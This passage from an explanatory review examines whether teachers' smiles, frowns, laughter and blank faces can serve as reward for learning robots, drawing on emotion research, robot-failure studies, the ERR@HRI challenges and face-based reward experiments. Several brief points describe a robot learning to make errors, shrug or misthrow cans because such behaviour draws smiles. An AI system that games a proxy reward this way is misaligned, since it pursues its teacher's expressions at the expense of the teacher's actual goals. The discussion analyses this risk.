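The students were alone in the room, so it isn't obvious why they smiled. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the students were being polite, coping, or communicating with someone they imagined. Politeness and imagined communication are plausible because the students were speaking to a camera and could expect somebody to watch the recording. A teacher who watches a robot in silence may smile less.

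### Friendly, superior and embarrassed smiles

Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues (2017), in *Functional smiles*, divide smiles into three types by social purpose. Reward smiles communicate pleasure or encourage someone, affiliative smiles create or maintain a friendly relationship, and dominance smiles assert superiority. To find out what people expect each type to look like, the researchers showed each of 43 American students 2,400 computer-animated faces. Every animation raised one or both lip corners and added up to four other movements at random. The students chose which type of smile each animation resembled, if any, and the researchers worked out which movements went with each answer.

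| Type of smile | Example the students read | Movements they associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Someone learns that they have got their dream job. | Both lip corners rise, and so do the eyebrows. |
| Affiliative | Someone thanks a person for help in a shop. | Both lip corners rise, and the lips press together. |
| Dominance | Someone meets an enemy after winning an important prize. | One lip corner rises more than the other, the nose wrinkles, and the upper lip and cheeks rise. |

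A program that sorted these patterns mistook affiliative smiles for reward smiles 21% of the time. That mistake would matter with a polite teacher, who might give the robot a friendly smile after a poor attempt. However, the students were judging animations, so their answers show what they expect smiles to look like. The employees who acted out frustration without smiling were presumably also following their expectations, which did not match real frustration well.

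While planning their experiment, Hoque and colleagues found that many people felt awkward the first time they looked into the camera, and either laughed or gave a very short answer. The researchers added a second question and used only the answers to that one as examples of neutral expressions. A robot's designer could similarly ignore the teacher's first few reactions.

People also smile to hide what they feel. Dawel and colleagues cite Matthew Ansfield's research on this and give the example of someone who smiles to hide anger at their boss. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the researcher has to know what the person actually feels. Sport makes this easier, since everyone can see who has won and lost.

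### Athletes and their audiences

The bowlers who smiled at their friends rather than at the pins come from Kraut and Johnston's *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), which also covers ice hockey fans and pedestrians. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols, in *Are smiles a sign of happiness?*, give the figures from that research and from two later studies:

| People observed | Smiling while engaged with others | Smiling at other times |
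|---|---|---|
| Bowlers (1979) | 42% | 4% |
| Ice hockey fans (1979) | 27% | 12% |
| Pedestrians (1979) | 62% | 12% |
| Olympic gold medallists at the award ceremony (1995) | up to 76% of the time | 10% of the time while waiting, 3% during the anthem |
| Bowlers after a strike (2003) | 78% | 9% |
| Football fans after a goal (2003) | 70% | 7% |

Some of the gold medallists later reported being about equally happy throughout the ceremony, so changes in happiness are unlikely to explain why they smiled much more when they received their medals than during the anthem. The hockey fans did smile more after something went well for their team, but the pedestrians smiled only slightly more in good weather.

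Other people can affect how much someone smiles without being in the room. Hoque and colleagues describe an experiment by Fridlund (1991) in which people who watched a pleasant video with friends smiled no more than people who only believed their friends were watching it elsewhere. Fridlund also lists earlier studies in which company affected the faces people made while tasting and smelling things.

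Crivelli and colleagues tested how an audience affects the smiles of judo fighters who have just won. They filmed 55 winners at a Spanish championship and used commercial video of another 119 from international competitions. Only 13 of the first group and 41 of the second smiled in the five to seven seconds after the match. The researchers focused mainly on Duchenne smiles, in which the cheeks rise (AU6) as well as the lip corners (AU12), because many psychologists regard these as signs of real pleasure. Of the 33 Duchenne smiles they counted, 31 occurred while the winner was interacting with the audience. In the international group, interacting multiplied the odds of a Duchenne smile by about 6. Winning a medal, which should make a fighter happier than winning an early round, multiplied them by about 2.6, but that result fell just short of statistical significance.

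Crivelli and colleagues conclude that interaction predicts smiling and happiness does not. The claim about happiness is too strong. They counted gestures towards the audience as interaction, including signs of triumph, but a winner may raise their arms and smile because they are delighted. Twenty of the Spanish medallists rated their happiness from 0 to 7, and those with Duchenne smiles averaged 6.3, compared with 5.3 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but 20 people are too few to rule out a real one.

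Matsumoto and Willingham got a very different result from photographs of judo fighters at the 2004 Olympics. Of 40 fighters who had just won a gold or bronze medal match, 29 (73%) showed Duchenne smiles. Only 31% of the medal winners in Crivelli's two groups showed them, so the importance of the matches doesn't explain the difference. The choice of photographs might explain it. As Crivelli and colleagues point out, Matsumoto and Willingham analysed 190 of the 2,735 pictures a sports photographer had taken, and a photographer may be more likely to catch a winner who is beaming at the crowd. The continuous video is probably a better guide to how often winners smile.

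But Crivelli and colleagues filmed only winners, so their study can't show whether a smile distinguishes winners from losers. The photographs include both, and Matsumoto's own account of that study, in *Culture and Emotional Expression*, reports that only one of the 42 losers smiled at the end of the match. A Duchenne smile was therefore about 30 times as probable from a winner as from a loser. That ratio is uncertain, since a second smiling loser would have halved it, but it is far higher than the ratio of 2 in the earlier example of the robot's teacher.

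The ratio was much lower at the medal ceremony, where 54 of the 56 medallists smiled as they received their medals. So at least 12 of the 14 silver medallists smiled, although none had smiled on losing the final. Athletes who had won their last match were therefore at most 1.2 times as likely to smile at the ceremony as those who had lost it. Matsumoto thinks the silver medallists either were hiding unpleasant feelings or had mixed ones.

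*Spontaneous facial expressions of emotion of congenitally and noncongenitally blind individuals* (2009) reports no differences between the expressions of blind and sighted athletes. According to San Francisco State University, many of the losers produced social smiles. People blind from birth cannot have copied these smiles from other faces, though someone may have told them to smile.

A teacher's face may show little just after the robot acts, before the teacher turns to anyone else, though a robot's designer might conclude that this is the best time to look. The Duchenne smiles that Crivelli and colleagues recorded took about 2.5 seconds to appear on average, and nearly all came while the winner was interacting with the audience.

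### Do raised cheeks show real pleasure?

If Duchenne smiles reliably accompanied pleasure, a robot could ignore polite and frustrated smiles by checking whether the cheeks were raised. The classic evidence for this link comes from *The Duchenne smile* (1990), in which Ekman and his colleagues filmed people watching pleasant and unpleasant films alone. Duchenne smiles were more common during the pleasant films and were associated with reports of positive emotion, while other smiles were not. At the Olympic medal ceremony, gold and bronze medallists were also more likely than silver medallists to show Duchenne smiles.

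Researchers took Duchenne smiles, which raise the cheeks, as a sign of real enjoyment partly because they believed few people could fake them. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* attributes to Frank and Ekman the estimate that only about 20% of people can raise their cheeks at will. Later experiments make this hard to believe. Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, found similar amounts of Duchenne smiling in people responding to something funny and people smiling on request. The magazine *The Psychologist* describes a study by Sarah Gunnery and colleagues in which 96 students acted out emotional situations. Duchenne smiles made up 31% of their smiles when they pretended to be truly pleased, for instance by a good exam grade, and 24% when they pretended to like a gift they didn't want.

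Raised cheeks can also have causes other than pleasure. Hoque and colleagues cite a study in which preschool children showed more Duchenne smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding. In *Smile Mimicry and Emotional Contagion in Audio-Visual Computer-Mediated Communication*, people on a video call raised their cheeks more when the other person was smiling. Their partner's cheerfulness may have made them cheerful too, in which case their pleasure was real but unrelated to the task. An experimenter who smiles at a teacher could have the same effect.

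Another explanation is that raised cheeks mostly reflect how strong a smile is. A broad smile pushes the cheeks up, and people tend to smile more broadly when they are more pleased, so Duchenne smiles could go with pleasure even if the cheeks showed nothing that the mouth didn't. *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, by Girard, Shandar and colleagues, examines this possibility. According to Carnegie Mellon University, 136 volunteers did tasks designed to cause amusement, embarrassment, fear or pain, then rated their emotions. Once the researchers accounted for the strength of each smile, the link between raised cheeks and amusement became much weaker.

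Gunnery's results fit this explanation, because the students' eyes tended to crinkle when their mouths smiled more strongly. Research on other expressions also fits. Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013), in *Darwin's Duchenne*, investigated whether tightened eyes show strong feeling in crying babies as well as smiling ones. *Observers Perceive the Duchenne Marker as Signaling Only Intensity for Sad Expressions* (2022) found that the same eye movement made sad faces look sadder but no more sincere.

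But strength may not be the whole explanation. In *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles*, posed smiles pulled the lip corners up more strongly than spontaneous ones but raised the cheeks less. If cheek raising depended only on how strongly the lip corners were pulled, the posed smiles should have raised the cheeks more.

*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* reviews the evidence and concludes that no single study fully supports the idea that Duchenne smiles work "solely as indicators" of pleasure. These smiles could still be useful to a robot if they were more common after good work than after bad, whether the useful signal was the raised cheeks or the strength of the smile.

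### Timing

The way a smile develops may help distinguish frustration from delight. Hoque and colleagues studied 34 silent clips of smiles, 20 from students filling in a form and 14 from students watching a video of a laughing baby. Software rated the strength of the smile in each frame from 0 to 100. The delighted smiles lasted 13.8 seconds on average, with an average strength of about 76, while the frustrated ones lasted 7.5 seconds, with an average strength of about 47. The most useful feature for telling them apart was the smile's overall slope, or how its strength rose or fell over the clip.

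The best of the four classifiers the researchers compared was right about 92% of the time and recognised every frustrated smile. Ten people who watched the same clips were right 69% of the time. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones, so their judgement that a smile was delighted had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

The classifier's advantage may be smaller in practice. It had only 34 examples, and the two groups of students differed in what they were doing as well as in how they felt. Students who were typing had to get back to the form, which could cut a smile short, whereas those watching a video could go on smiling. The people on the video call similarly smiled less during a demanding task than while introducing themselves. To rule out an effect of the activity, researchers would have to compare frustrated and delighted people doing the same thing.

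A long smile may also mean different things in different people. In *Psychopathic traits alter facial expression of posed and spontaneous smiles* (2026), longer and more intense smiles were associated with less pleasant feelings in people with stronger psychopathic traits. A robot that waits more than seven seconds to see how a smile develops may have moved on to the next can by then, which makes it harder to tell what the teacher was smiling at.

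### Frowns of concentration

Frowns are ambiguous too. *Facial expressions in various emotional states in congenitally blind and sighted subjects* (2009) reports similar eyebrow movements in concentration, sadness and anger. People also furrow their brows when confused, and a teacher might frown while lifting a heavy crate or facing a sunny window.

These frowns make each reaction less informative. In the earlier example with invented figures, the teacher frowned at 25% of dull errors and 5% of good work, so a frown had a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the error. If bright light adds 10 percentage points to both, the rates become 35% and 15%, and the ratio falls to about 2.3. Averaging over many attempts or subtracting the teacher's expression just before each action would still help, because the light affects both equally.

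Concentration and confusion are harder to correct for, since they depend on what the robot is doing. Suppose the robot picks up a crushed object that could be a can or a paper cup. The teacher leans in and frowns while trying to identify it, and the robot correctly puts it in the bin. If this happens every time, a robot that treats frowns as punishment will learn to leave such objects alone. The robot would do better to hold the object still until the teacher has had a good look, and ignore the frown in the meantime.

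### Blank faces

A teacher whose face doesn't move may be satisfied, bored or looking at their phone, and after many repetitions of a task may be both satisfied and bored. Even strong feelings don't always produce an expression. Of the 174 judo winners whom Crivelli and colleagues studied, 120 (69%) didn't smile in the first few seconds after winning. Some Olympic losers showed no emotion.

Gaze-tracking software could help the robot handle a teacher's inattention. If the teacher was looking elsewhere when the robot acted, the robot can leave its estimates unchanged, as TAMER does when nobody presses a key. Gaze is less useful for telling a satisfied teacher from one who noticed a mistake but doesn't care much about it.

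When the teacher is watching, a blank face can still be evidence. In the invented example, the teacher neither smiles nor frowns after 65% of good work, 55% of dull errors and 25% of comic failures. A blank face is therefore 2.6 times as likely after good work as after a comic failure, and slightly more likely than after a dull error. A robot given these rates would treat a blank face as evidence of good work. With fixed rewards, a blank face earns the robot 0, which is less than it gets when the teacher smiles at a can in the plant pot.

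## Smiles and laughter when a robot fails

People smile at robots that make mistakes, much as they do at a web form that keeps rejecting their answers. Roboticists first documented this in recordings of experiments that had gone wrong, and later programmed robots to make mistakes.

### Early recordings of robot errors

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) examined 201 videos of 137 people from five earlier experiments. A robot bartender served drinks, a robot helped people build wooden toys, another asked pedestrians for directions, and people taught a small humanoid called NAO to pick up and place objects. The researchers found 578 errors. In 427, the robot broke a social convention, for example by asking again for directions it had already acknowledged. The other 151 were technical failures, such as dropping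 an object.

The researchers counted 314 smiles, 98 laughs, 124 grimaces and 46 raised eyebrows during these errors. Some people smiled more than once, so at most 54% of the errors drew a smile. People smiled an average of 0.69 times per technical failure and 0.46 times per social error, and they laughed about three times as often at technical failures as at social errors. They also looked at the robot 434 times and at the experimenter 230 times.

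Giuliani and colleagues chose only videos that contained an error and coded only what people did during the errors, so these counts can't be compared with how often people smiled when the robot worked properly. People may smile at a robot bartender even when it makes no mistakes. The researchers suspected that the smiles showed frustration, because frustrated students had smiled at the web form, but they had no reports of how their own participants felt.

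### A robot programmed to fail

In *To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), a NAO robot interviewed 45 people and gave them LEGO tasks. It made eight harmless mistakes with 21 of them, including interrupting, repeating a word as if stuck in a loop, and failing to grasp a board the person was holding out. It also told these participants to throw three blocks on the floor, and most did.

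The researchers had video of 19 of these people, covering 152 mistakes. The participants visibly reacted to 122 of the mistakes (80%). Most often they looked towards or away from the robot (69 times). They smiled or laughed 59 times and made other facial expressions, such as frowns and raised eyebrows, 23 times. Unlike in the earlier videos, people smiled and laughed about equally often at social and technical errors. The researchers did not report how often people smiled at the robot that made no mistakes, so this experiment has no baseline for smiles either.

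The study shows that people can like a robot without approving of what it does. Participants gave the faulty robot an average of 4.30 out of 5 for likability and the flawless one 3.93. Yet most had noticed the mistakes, and seven said they would change the faulty behaviour. When the researchers asked about the mistakes, ten people made positive comments, such as calling them funny, and seven made negative ones, such as calling them confusing.

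Mirnig and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment by Marco Ragni and colleagues in which people competed against a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. People enjoyed the contest more when the robot made errors, but rated it less competent, reliable and intelligent. If their faces showed their enjoyment, a robot that took smiles as approval would have learned to make errors, just as the sorting robot learned to throw cans at the plant.

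### Smiles that change direction with the task

The robot's appearance affects how people react to its failures. Kontogiorgos, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioural Responses to Robot Conversational Failures* that a human-like robot's failures had a stronger effect on where people looked than a smart speaker's did. With the speaker, people responded more through speech.

A year later, *A Systematic Cross-Corpus Analysis of Human Reactions to Robot Conversational Failures* (Kontogiorgos, Tran and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing baseline by comparing people's faces after failures with their faces when nothing had gone wrong. The study used recordings of two tasks. In one, 44 people made spring rolls with instructions from a robot or smart speaker, which sometimes named the wrong ingredient, repeated itself or answered late. In the other, people and a NAO robot had 103 conversations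 in which they ranked items by importance, for example for survival in a desert. This robot sometimes ignored people, gave wrong answers or asked them to repeat themselves.

Software measured the strength of each facial movement while people were speaking:

| Movement | Cooking, no failure | Cooking, failure | Ranking, no failure | Ranking, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised lip corners (AU12) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
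| Raised cheeks (AU6) | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People smiled more after failures when cooking but less when ranking items. Treating a smile as a sign of failure would therefore help a robot in the cooking task but mislead it in the ranking task, and the reverse is true of the usual rule that a smile means approval. Kontogiorgos and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference, or that people in one experiment may have realised the failures were deliberate. Another possible explanation is that a ranking discussion that goes well is a friendly conversation, which gives people many reasons to smile.

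The researchers then trained software to detect failures. Using the face, gaze and head position, it was right about 64% of the time for cooking and 63% for ranking, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding people's voices and words raised this to 75% and 77%. But the visual signals didn't help when the software was trained on one task and tested on the other. Software trained on ranking and tested on cooking was right only 41% of the time, worse than guessing. A link between smiling and failure that reverses from one task to the other would produce this kind of result, though the cameras' different positions may have contributed.

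Looking at the robot was more consistent. People did this more after failures in both tasks.

### What users themselves considered a mistake

In most of this research, the experimenter decides what counts as an error. *Should robots display what they hear?* points out that users may find a robot's behaviour entirely appropriate even when it is technically an error. Software trained on the experimenter's labels may then look for a reaction to something the user never noticed. In the LEGO experiment, the robot twice fell silent for 15 seconds, and people missed 10 of the 38 silences, mostly because they were still busy with the bricks.

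Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, avoided this problem by asking the users. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot with a human-like face. The robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether they thought it had made a mistake. They marked 27% of about 2,600 exchanges as mistakes.

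The researchers trained several versions of a program to predict these answers from video of the user. They measured each version by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake higher than a randomly chosen exchange without one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best version scored 0.48. The method could detect confusion in short internet clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral, where it scored 0.78.

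People did little better. Seventeen annotators watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and were right 56% of the time on average. Only six of the clips showed mistakes, so someone who answered "no mistake" every time would have been right 70% of the time, which was also the best annotator's score. The annotators identified 50% of the mistakes but also saw mistakes in 41% of the other clips, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. They agreed with one another no more than chance would predict.

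This is unusually direct evidence about the link between evaluation and facial expression, because the button recorded the user's own judgement of what the robot had just said. Users often judged that the robot had made a mistake without showing it in any way that other people could recognise. However, Janssens and colleagues note that the button may have reduced the need to show disapproval. The mistakes also had no consequences for the users, and the robot never responded to their reactions. A teacher who has no button and sees the robot change its behaviour after a frown might be more expressive.

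### Bystanders watching failures

In bystander experiments, people watch videos of failures instead of interacting with a robot. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks, and software reconstructed the whole face from the images. Each participant watched 10 videos of robots failing, 10 of people failing and 10 in which nothing went wrong.

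The researchers analysed recordings of 25 people. The best model was right 65.8% of the time about whether a person was reacting to a failure, when tested on people who weren't in its training data. A model that used OpenFace and an ordinary camera was right 60.6% of the time. About 58% of the video frames came from the videos without a failure, so neither model did much better than a program that always answered "no failure" would. The people in the test had watched the same 30 videos as the people in the training data, so the test doesn't show how well the model would recognise reactions to other failures.

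Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained the model on 5% of a person's recordings and tested it on most of the rest. This suggests that people have their own ways of reacting, which a robot could learn. But the researchers picked the 5% at random, so some training moments probably came within seconds of test moments. Accuracy may be lower for a teacher's reactions on another day.

### The ERR@HRI challenges

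Since 2024, a series of public competitions called ERR@HRI has let research teams test their software on the same recordings. Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025), in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, and Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, describe the first three. The organisers of each one published the results of a basic model for other teams to beat:

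| Year | Recordings | What the software had to detect | Basic model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 employees talking to a robot well-being coach | The robot's mistakes | F1 of 54 |
| 2024 | The same | The user's awkwardness | F1 of 57 |
| 2025 | 42 people talking to a social robot or voice assistant | The robot's errors | 40% detected, with 163 false alarms |
| 2025 | The same | The user's attempts to correct the robot | 29% detected, with 97 false alarms |
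| 2026 | 45 people watching videos, most of them of failures | Whether the video showed a failure | F1 of 50 |
| 2026 | 29 people watching clips that stopped before the outcome | Whether the viewer expected a bad outcome | AUC of 0.56 |

The 2024 and 2026 results are at best slightly better than chance, even though the 2024 model also used voice and posture. The 2025 model used voices and words as well as faces. Some teams beat the basic models in 2025 and 2026, so software can do better than these figures.

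The 2024 recordings also show how often people look uncomfortable when the robot is not making a mistake. Two annotators marked when the robot was making a mistake and when the user looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable (awkwardness). The published totals imply that users showed awkwardness for about 35% of the time when the robot was making a mistake and 14% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favour of a mistake. But the robot was working properly most of the time, so about two-thirds of the awkwardness occurred without a mistake. Some of that may have been a delayed reaction to a mistake that had just ended.

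In 2025, annotators counted 414 errors by the robot but only 224 attempts by users to interrupt and correct it. Cao and colleagues note that users did not react to every error, and that they sometimes tried to correct behaviour the designers had intended. A robot that treated every correction as a sign of malfunction would therefore sometimes look for faults that didn't exist, though it might still learn what the user wanted.

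### Reactions before and during an error

People can react before anything has gone wrong. The clips that stopped before the outcome lasted about two seconds on average and showed a robot or person in the middle of a task. Viewers predicted whether it would end well or badly. The basic model's estimates of those predictions from the viewers' faces were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

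Even perfect software would have detected only what the viewers expected. Suppose the sorting robot's gripper tilts and the teacher winces, but the can lands safely in the bin. The teacher winced at the tilt, so a robot that took the wince as feedback on the result would treat a success as a failure. The wince could still help prevent accidents, since a robot that stopped whenever its teacher looked alarmed might drop fewer jars.

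It can also be hard to decide when an error begins. In Giuliani and colleagues' study, a robot bartender was about to pick up the wrong bottle. One coder marked the error as starting when its hand moved towards the bottles, while another waited until it was clear which bottle it would take. They agreed to use the moment when the customer could tell that a mistake was coming. The errors in those videos lasted 18 seconds on average, and people sometimes stood still at the start. A robot that checked only the first second or two might therefore see a motionless face and miss the laugh that followed.

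### Why people laugh

One possible cause is incongruity. A robot bartender that keeps asking for the same order breaks the normal pattern of buying a drink, which can be funny. Giuliani and colleagues describe a customer who smiled and laughed while the robot repeatedly asked his companion for an order. He stopped smiling when the experimenter announced a system error, although the robot went on asking. Perhaps the behaviour was no longer funny once he had an explanation, or he may just have turned his attention to the experimenter.

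Amusement does not fully explain the laughter, because people laughed mostly when they could see the experimenter, about 0.22 times per error. When they couldn't, the published averages work out to one laugh in 158 errors. Smiles fell much less, from 0.56 to 0.41 per error. This suggests that laughing was largely a way of communicating with other people, as Fridlund's theory would predict, while smiling depended less on having an audience. However, only the toy-building experiment always hid the experimenter, so the task may account for part of the difference.

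People may also smile from embarrassment when a robot fails. One participant in the LEGO experiment thought the mistake was their own. In the earlier videos, people looked at the experimenter twice as often during technical failures as during social errors, and smiled more. They may have been embarrassed, but they may equally have wanted help or been sharing a joke. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants beforehand that any problems would be the robot's fault. That half should smile less than the others if the smiles come from embarrassment, and just as much if they come from amusement.

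People might also smile with relief. Someone relieved that a problem was over should smile once the robot recovered. Giuliani and colleagues counted smiles during errors, so this kind of relief probably explains few of them. Relief that a mistake was harmless could come sooner, so it might explain some of them.

Sympathy for the robot would help explain why people liked the faulty NAO. Giuliani and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Elizabeth Carter and colleagues in which people threw a ball to a humanoid robot. People smiled more when the robot responded to a missed catch with gestures such as a shrug. The robot missed the ball with or without the gesture, so the gesture must have produced the extra smiles, but people may have found it endearing or funny. Either way, a robot could get more smiles by shrugging without catching any better.

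Low stakes probably make several of these reactions more likely, since it is easier to laugh at a dropped bottle when the drop has no serious consequences. But Janssens and colleagues suggest that a lack of consequences may also be why their users showed so little reaction. Both could be true if people laugh at conspicuous harmless mistakes and ignore dull ones. To test this, researchers would have to keep the mistake the same and vary its consequences.

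### Costly failures, teachers and bystanders

Comparing social errors with technical failures does not show how people react to serious mistakes, because either kind can be trivial or serious. The NAO's failure to grasp a LEGO board was technical but trivial, whereas a social error could be serious if a hospital robot interrupted a patient describing a symptom.

People's opinions of robots do seem to depend on how serious the failure is. Mirnig and colleagues describe a 2010 online survey in which a service robot's mistake strongly lowered people's ratings of it. In another, from 2016, people also rated failing robots poorly, and a recovery strategy improved their ratings by an amount that depended on the severity of the failure and the risk involved. These surveys didn't record faces. People probably smile less when a robot drops someone's dinner than when it repeats a word, but the mistakes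 in the LEGO experiment were harmless, so they can't show how much less.

Teachers are also in a different position from the people in most of these experiments. The cooks had to sort out the robot's mistakes by talking to it, whereas bystanders could only watch. A teacher whose face trains a robot may sit and watch like a bystander, but has more reason to care about the result. The 2015 collection includes 11 videos of people teaching a NAO, but Giuliani and colleagues did not report the teachers' reactions separately. Mirnig and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment in which people taught a robot to dance, but it had very few participants. For now, designers have to estimate teachers' reactions to failures mainly from people who were not teaching.

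### Detecting an event and evaluating it

Most of these experiments compare failures with times when nothing went wrong. Software that can tell the two apart may have learned to recognise disapproval, or only that something unexpected happened. To find out which, researchers would also need to include unexpected successes, such as a can that bounces off the rim and falls into the bin.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that 10% of the robot's actions are failures, 10% are lucky successes and 80% are routine. The teacher looks up and laughs after 60% of the failures, 60% of the lucky successes and 10% of the routine actions. When the teacher reacts, the probability of a failure rises from 10% to 30%, and so does the probability of a lucky success. Together, they raise the probability that something unexpected has happened from 20% to 60%. The reaction is therefore good evidence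 of an unexpected event, but it doesn't help the robot tell whether the teacher welcomed it.

The cooking and ranking recordings fit this distinction. In both tasks people looked at the robot more after a failure, which suggests that they had noticed something, but a robot can't use a look alone as reward because it isn't positive or negative. Smiles, which the simplest designs treat as positive, increased after failures in one task and decreased in the other.

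A robot could still use a laugh or a sudden look by combining it with what it already knows. If its sensors show that it has just dropped a jar, it can reasonably infer that the teacher is reacting to a failure. If it can't tell what happened, it could leave its reward estimates unchanged and ask. Janssens and colleagues similarly recommend designing robots to deliberately ask for feedback where they need it.

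## Experiments that turned facial reactions into reward

A smaller group of researchers fed people's facial reactions to an agent that was learning a task, whereas in most of the experiments on robot failures, the robot did not learn from reactions. Some of these researchers set a reward value for each expression in advance. Others trained software to estimate the values, using recordings in which they already knew whether something good or bad had happened.

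### Fixed values for expressions

In an early experiment, described in *Affect and Learning* (Broekens, 2007), a simulated robot learned a task while a person watched and made approving or disapproving faces at a camera. Software classed each expression as positive or negative, and the robot added a fixed number for it to the ordinary reward from the task. Li and colleagues mention that the software relied on nine stickers on the person's face. The robot learned significantly faster with the extra reward than without it. Because the robot also received the ordinary reward, the experiment doesn't show that a robot could learn from faces alone.

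In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used software to sort the teacher's facial expressions into eight categories. They counted a happy face as +1 and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad face as −1. They assigned no value to neutral or surprised faces.

Their agent kept two models. One (*Q*) estimated the future reward from the task, and the other (*H*) predicted the teacher's feedback, as TAMER does. The agent usually chose the action with the highest value of

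*a* × *Q* + *b* × *H*

Both weights started at 1, but *b* shrank by 0.01% at every step, so the teacher's influence halved about every 6,900 steps. The teacher guided the agent early on, and the task's own reward took over later. A teacher who laughed at mistakes would mislead this agent only for a while, but could keep misleading a household robot that had no other source of reward.

Arakawa and colleagues did most of their tests with simulated teachers, programs that gave +1 when the agent moved closer to its goal and −1 otherwise. Adding this feedback to the task's reward helped the agent learn when the feedback arrived immediately, but the benefit largely disappeared when the feedback was up to two steps late.

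Arakawa and colleagues used a real face only in a demonstration, in which a small robot car found its way through a maze while a person watched. The software mistook positive feedback for negative, or the reverse, about 15% of the time. They report that the car still learned well, but they show its progress in a video and give no figures. Random errors of this kind, like the faulty camera's in the earlier example, would leave the ranking of the actions unchanged. The demonstration therefore tested whether the car could cope with unreliable software, but not whether it could cope with a teacher who smiles at the wrong things.

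Li and colleagues describe two robots that were tested with more people. Gordon and colleagues tested a robot tutor with 34 preschool children over two months. Its reward was a weighted sum of the child's valence (how pleasant the child seemed to feel) and engagement, with weights the designers chose beforehand. Leite and colleagues tested a chess companion with 40 children, and rewarded it when a child's valence improved after it tried to be supportive. Valence suits these robots better than it suits a robot that sorts cans for recycling, because the designers wanted the children to feel better.

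### One user who taught an agent to read their face

In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) let the agent learn what expressions meant. They report that only a button had a preset value, though Li and colleagues describe the system as using preset values for expressions.

The task was a simulation inspired by artificial arms. The agent chose a grip for an object, then moved forward to grasp it. If the user disliked the grip, they pressed the button, which took 5 points from the agent and sent it back to choose again. The agent received no other reward. Ten times a second, it received the positions of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. It had no information about the object or even the grip it had chosen.

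At first the agent moved forward regardless of the user's expression. The user tended to press a button if it moved forward when they looked displeased, but not when they looked pleased. The agent learned to predict these presses from the user's expression, so it kept changing grips until the user looked pleased before moving forward.

In the hardest test, every object was new. With the camera-equipped agent, the user pressed the button 137.4 times on average over 15 objects, or about 9 per object. With a comparison agent that could identify the object and grip but had no camera, the user pressed it 623.6 times, or about 42 per object. The comparison agent was at a serious disadvantage because nothing it learned about one object applied to the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the comparison agent did better than the one with the camera.

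All these results come from one well-trained user, whom Veeriah and colleagues asked to make simple, repeatable expressions. The agent did not start with a table of values for expressions, but the user was in effect following one. The agent also never learned which grip suited which object, so it would need to see the user's face every time it picked something up.

### Training Mario in a museum

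Li and colleagues worked with far more people: 561 museum visitors, who trained their Mario agents in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. The researchers kept the data from 498 of them. Most of the others had misunderstood the instructions, got stuck and pressed keys at random, or interrupted their relatives.

The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help to train Mario, and showed some a leaderboard with the scores of everyone in the group. They then trained a neural network on two-second clips of the visitors' faces, each centred on a key press, to predict whether the visitor had pressed the key for good or bad. There were about 207,000 clips, and the researchers always tested the network on people who were not in its training data.

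| Condition | Visitors | Good presses recognised | Bad presses recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Told that faces count, and leaderboard | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Random guesses were right 50% or 51% of the time. The visitors who knew only about the keys are the closest to teachers giving implicit feedback. For them, the network predicted "good" after 62% of good presses and 31% of bad ones, a likelihood ratio of 2. For visitors who had both the instruction and the leaderboard, the ratio was about 3.2.

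Part of that improvement probably comes from exaggerated expressions. Telling visitors that their expressions mattered made their mouths move more, and the leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face. The network also had an advantage that a robot would lack, because it only had to classify moments when the visitor had pressed a key and so had an opinion to express.

To test whether agents could learn from these predictions, Li and colleagues replaced each key press in the recordings with the network's prediction, trained new agents on the result, and tested them in the game. In three of the four conditions, the agents did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the real key presses, simplified to good or bad. Li and colleagues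 call these scores close, although the first is half the second and both are far below the 100 points earned for finishing a level.

Random errors average out over enough reactions, but visitors may have given too few for 66% accuracy to help much. Errors at that rate shrink the difference in average feedback between good and bad actions to about a third of its true size, so an agent needs many more reactions, and no visitor trained for more than 15 minutes. The network may also have consistently misread some visitors, and those errors would not average out.

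The score was also an imperfect measure of what the visitors wanted, since an agent could have lost points by correctly following its teacher. After a while, many visitors began to teach Mario extras such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points, and even agents trained on the real presses started to score worse.

Li and colleagues decided it was too early to test a live agent that learned from faces, partly because a person might smile for reasons unrelated to the agent.

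### A taxi that earned its teachers money

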